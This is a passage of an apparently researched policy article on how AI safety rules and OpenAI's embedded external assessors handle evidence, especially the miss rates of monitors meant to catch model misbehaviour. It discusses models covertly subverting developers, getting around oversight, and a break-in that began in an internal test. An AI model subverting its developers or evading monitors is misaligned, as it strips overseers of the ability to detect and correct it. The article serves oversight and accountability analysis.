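But the Code lets companies estimate risk in words alone. It doesn't set a confidence level or require a false-negative rate for each safeguard. Companies send the full report to the EU's AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only in some circumstances, so the public may never see the evidence.

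California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is binding but requires less. The largest developers must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, judge whether their safeguards are adequate, and use outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

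SB 53 doesn't specify how good the evidence must be or require developers to report error rates or uncertainty. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer might break this rule by claiming that an untested filter blocks 99% of attacks, but probably wouldn't break it by publishing nothing about the filter's miss rate. The law therefore discourages exaggeration but also gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave figures out.

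The quality of the evidence then depends largely on what companies choose to put in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold companies accountable. It examines what 12 frameworks commit companies to do, assessing them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

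OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of rules. Published in May 2026, it covers models that the company has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. This limit matters because the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test.

The STREAM standard, which researchers proposed in August 2025, comes closest to treating error rates properly. It applies to reports on tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Developers have to report each score with its uncertainty and the number of runs, compare the model with human performance, and describe how they elicited the model's abilities. They also have to describe the graders, including how well any automated grader agrees with human experts. Reports should also state what results would have led the developer to a different conclusion,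 which is the information Stein-Perlman found missing.

STREAM is voluntary. It covers tests of what a model can do, so a report could follow all of it without giving the miss rate of any safeguard.

| | Quality of evidence | Uncertainty | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Valid, reproducible tests | A safety margin, but no set confidence level | Tests of safeguards, but no required rate |
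| SB 53 | Summaries of assessments and results | No requirement | No requirement, but a ban on misleading statements |
| STREAM | Details of the test, elicitation and human comparison | A measure of uncertainty for each score | Checks on the grader, nothing on safeguards |

None of the three would require a developer to disclose that it had not measured a monitor's miss rate. *Audit Cards* (2025) found a similar gap in older rules, most of which gave no guidance on rigorous reporting. It also found that most evaluation reports left out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

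The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, writes that without technical standards for capability tests, it is hard to compare different assessors' results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. In a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI argued that international standards could provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

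On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building models beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI thinks the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability.

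If other developers agreed, whether anyone could build a more capable model would depend partly on how well monitors can catch an existing model's misbehaviour. Developers would have a strong incentive to report a high figure, so the standard would need to specify the test cases and who runs the test. OpenAI concedes that interpreting such standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

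### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside reviewers can check an error rate only if the developer gives them the data. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent assessors "employee-like access" to the company. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
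| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

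ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models.

METR is in the best position to estimate a miss rate because it can sample records of the model's attempts at tasks as well as the monitors' records. It could audit a random sample of the attempts that no monitor flagged, as described earlier for a filter. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of the monitors, but haven't settled its scope.

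Apollo will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz lists:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claim that models have not attempted subversion depends on the claim that OpenAI's monitors would detect such attempts. If the monitors would catch only half of all attempts, three independent attempts would all go unnoticed one time in eight. Apollo would therefore benefit from measuring detection first, using cases where researchers know that a model was attempting subversion.

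Apollo's reports will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. Listing those questions is equivalent to an auditor's scope limitation and is the most useful of the published terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

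Critics quickly objected that this was much less than employee-like access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may talk to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. METR wrote then that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

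Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

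These limits weaken reassuring findings much more than worrying ones. If Apollo finds a serious problem using the documents and people OpenAI selected, the problem is real. But if it finds none, there could still be one that only people OpenAI didn't select knew about.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list. Nathan Calvin, who also criticized the METR agreement's narrow scope, considers the projects a reasonable first step. Transluce and OpenAI plan to hold a second assessment, lasting eight weeks, in early 2027. It would include examining how test results affect release decisions.

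More access would also give the assessors more material than they could read themselves. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and too much material to analyze alone, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The agents were acting as graders, so an assessor who relies on them should plant known problems in the material and report how many the agents find.

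Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessor with that job could, for example, count how often staff paused an activity when they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a critical alert was false.
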